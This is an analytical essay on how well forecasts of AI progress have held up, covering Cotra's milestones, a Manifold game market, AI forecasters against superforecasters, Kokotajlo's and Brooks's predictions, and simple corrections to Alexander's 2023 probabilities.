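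Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics well ahead of schedule, games a bit ahead and video about on schedule. The number of successes does not show this by itself, because AI had passed about four tasks by then and her probabilities implied about 3.7, assuming that its chance of passing each remaining task stayed constant over time. Her conclusion depends on how easily AI passed some tasks and how close it was to passing others.

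The AI Futures Project and AI Digest repeated the survey for 2026, again asking about test scores, revenue and public opinion (AI Futures Project, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*). Those forecasts can be scored once the year is over.

### A market on an unfamiliar type of game

The Manifold market *Will an AI be able to play a type of video game* was similar to Alexander's no-practice forecast, but its deadline was two years earlier. To resolve yes, it needed only one case of an AI reaching human level within an hour at a kind of game it had never played, such as a shooter after training on platform games. If the result was unclear, the market's creator would ask three people who knew the game and accept the majority view. In July 2025 the market's probability was 26%.

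The evidence at the deadline favoured a no. SIMA 2 had mostly followed instructions in its two unfamiliar games, and the best general models still did very badly at new games in early 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had mastered ARC-AGI-3's private puzzles. A puzzle may not be the "type of video game" that traders had in mind, but the same question with a deadline one year later would have been much more likely to resolve yes. Traders who said no in 2025 could easily have been right about the deadline but still overestimated how long the ability would take to arrive.

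Forecasters have also disagreed about when AI would match them at forecasting. In a 2025 podcast, the election forecaster Nate Silver expected this to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one to two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on its test, which includes questions from Manifold and Metaculus. The comparison is imperfect because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

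Metaculus runs a harder comparison, in which people and AI answer the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) reports that in the spring 2026 round, ten professional forecasters still beat the bots across 99 questions on subjects from elections to AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) also casts doubt on many earlier claims that AI had caught up, because researchers had tested models on past events and the answers may have leaked. Cowen's forecast looks far better than Silver's, but whether it has come true depends on the test.

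### Kokotajlo's story of 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year story of how AI might develop up to 2026. He later founded the AI Futures Project and became the lead author of *AI 2027*. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 claims from the first three years of the story.

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
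|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share he got right fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third, which is to be expected when each year of a story builds on the one before. The grader spent about an hour judging the claims, mostly by intuition. Some claims were vague, such as "the hype is building", and none came with probabilities, so they have no Brier score. Still, few people in 2021 expected companies to spend so much on language models or to recover the cost of training within about a year.

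Kokotajlo discussed the later years of his forecast in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had expected models to write notes to themselves before answering, to work in groups that check each other's results, and to become useful assistants by 2026. He had also expected new chip factories sooner and far more AI propaganda, with political groups splitting off into separate versions of the internet.

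He was wrong about video games too. He had imagined that companies would train models on games, and that assistants would play games with their users for fun. He now thinks he should have done more arithmetic. Processing a game's pictures in real time is expensive, and an assistant that plays *Minecraft* would bring in little extra money. His mistake matters for Alexander's two game forecasts because companies may be slow to develop an ability that few customers will pay for, even when they know how to train it. The improvement in 2026 came largely from models that companies had built for other work.

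### Brooks and the predictions of delay

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel. He wanted to temper what he saw as excessive excitement, and he promised to review the predictions every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year. After five years, Brooks (2023) counted 14 predictions as accurate and one as too pessimistic, and for the first time marked one as too optimistic.

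In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) now thinks he was slightly too optimistic overall, although critics had called him a pessimist. He gives robots that help elderly people in and out of bed as an example of something that still isn't close. In 2018, his prediction that electric cars would not make up 30% of US car sales before 2027 offended some readers. The share was below 8.5% in 2025.

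Brooks's "no earlier than" predictions are easier to get right than they look. A prediction that something would not arrive before 2028 counts as accurate if it is never built, even if the forecaster expected it in 2029. Someone who made only such predictions, with late dates, could have a perfect record without knowing when anything would happen. He partly allows for this by using a separate colour for predictions that were technically right but much too hopeful.

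Forecasts are harder to judge when their terms change meaning. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks counts taxis that can call on a remote human operator as driverless when judging his prediction that 50 large US cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. That prediction looks safe, since Waymo had service in five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. But he also predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Under the same relaxed definition, Waymo's existing service has arguably already disproved that prediction, which he still lists as open.

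Brooks had also expected a conversational AI that carried long-term context to be in use by 2025, but in January 2026 he judged that none yet did so properly. Many people whose assistants keep notes on earlier conversations would probably disagree. His record is most convincing on robots and vehicles, where an observer can see whether the machine does the job.

### Do the errors run one way?

The records above suggest that forecasters underestimate how well AI will do on tests and overestimate how much it will be used in the world. Most groups underestimated test results. Results beat expectations on all four AI questions from the 2022 tournament and on four of the five tests in the 2025 survey. If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least eight of nine results would beat them about 2% of the time. But all nine results depended on the same advances in language models,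 and two of the margins in 2025 were tiny. Forecasts can also be too high, as in the *AI 2027* scenario.

Forecasts were too low partly because people underestimated how quickly training methods would improve. A comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Alexander's review of Cotra's older model of when AI would transform the world. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing, but she assumed that better methods would increase what a given amount of computing could do by 30% a year. The true figure was about 200%. Over five years, her rate would produce a 3.7-fold increase, compared with 243-fold at the higher rate.

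The rule works less well for real-world use. Kokotajlo expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by 2026 and now puts the figure in the billions. Most forecasters in 2025 also underestimated revenue. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, however, predicted a yearly revenue rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. *How did Leo do* (2026) put the best figure at $60 billion a few months before that deadline.

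The pattern is clearer for physical technology. Chip factories, household robots, driverless taxis and carbon capture all came later than many people expected. A taxi company needs cars, depots and permits in every city, while a chatbot company can add a paying customer in a minute. Alexander's remaining forecasts depend little on physical infrastructure, since AI can write a poem, make a film or play a game entirely on computers. They do require human judges, or at least human standards of comparison, and automatically marked tests are less informative about how AI will do by those standards.

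The choice of questions probably exaggerates how often forecasters underestimated AI progress. People write questions about tasks that are easy to specify, and Cotra notes that such tasks are also easier for AI. Companies may then train their models for those tests. Timing adds another bias, because a success can be scored as soon as it happens, while a failure usually cannot be scored until the deadline. Of Alexander's five forecasts for 2028, the one about a cartoon clip already counts as too cautious, but a failure to make a studio-quality film cannot count in his favour until the deadline. Readers also remember a scenario such as Kokotajlo's because it predicted events well, and forget the ones that did not.

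Lenient grading can make a forecasting record look better than it is. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own predictions, counted as correct its prediction that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American-led frontier "on a major leaderboard". Kimi K3 had come first in a web development ranking, which satisfied the wording but did not mean that China had the best model overall. A stricter grader, looking only at general ability, would have marked the prediction wrong.

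### Correcting a probability from 2023

There are two simple ways to correct an old forecast for unexpectedly fast progress. If AI moves 50% faster than expected, the top of Cotra's range, a five-year forecast becomes a forecast for seven and a half years of progress. When success is equally likely in any month until it happens, a probability p becomes:

1 − (1 − p)^1.5

The other way is to multiply the odds. In the 2022 tournament, the specialists gave the AI results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Tripling the superforecasters' odds would have raised their forecast to about the specialists' level, which was still too low.

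| Alexander's forecast | 2023 probability | If progress is 50% faster | If the odds triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| Any game, unlimited practice | 25% | 35% | 50% |
| Any game, no practice | 10% | 15% | 25% |
| Studio-quality film | 2% | 3% | 6% |

The smaller correction seems better for a typical forecast by Alexander. He was not among the superforecasters in the table, his six AI forecasts from 2018 show no sign of excessive caution, and his other technology forecasts were too hopeful. The early cartoon clip is a reason to make the correction slightly larger. Tripling the odds may be fair for games, where Cotra also found progress ahead of schedule. Tripling them is harder to justify for film, since she found video only roughly on track.

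Neither correction makes the film milestone likely, because even tripling the odds raises a 2% forecast to only about 6%. Both corrections also leave the no-practice forecast well below the even chance that the game results of late 2026 support. The even-chance estimate already reflects the unexpectedly fast progress, so tripling its odds would count the same evidence twice.
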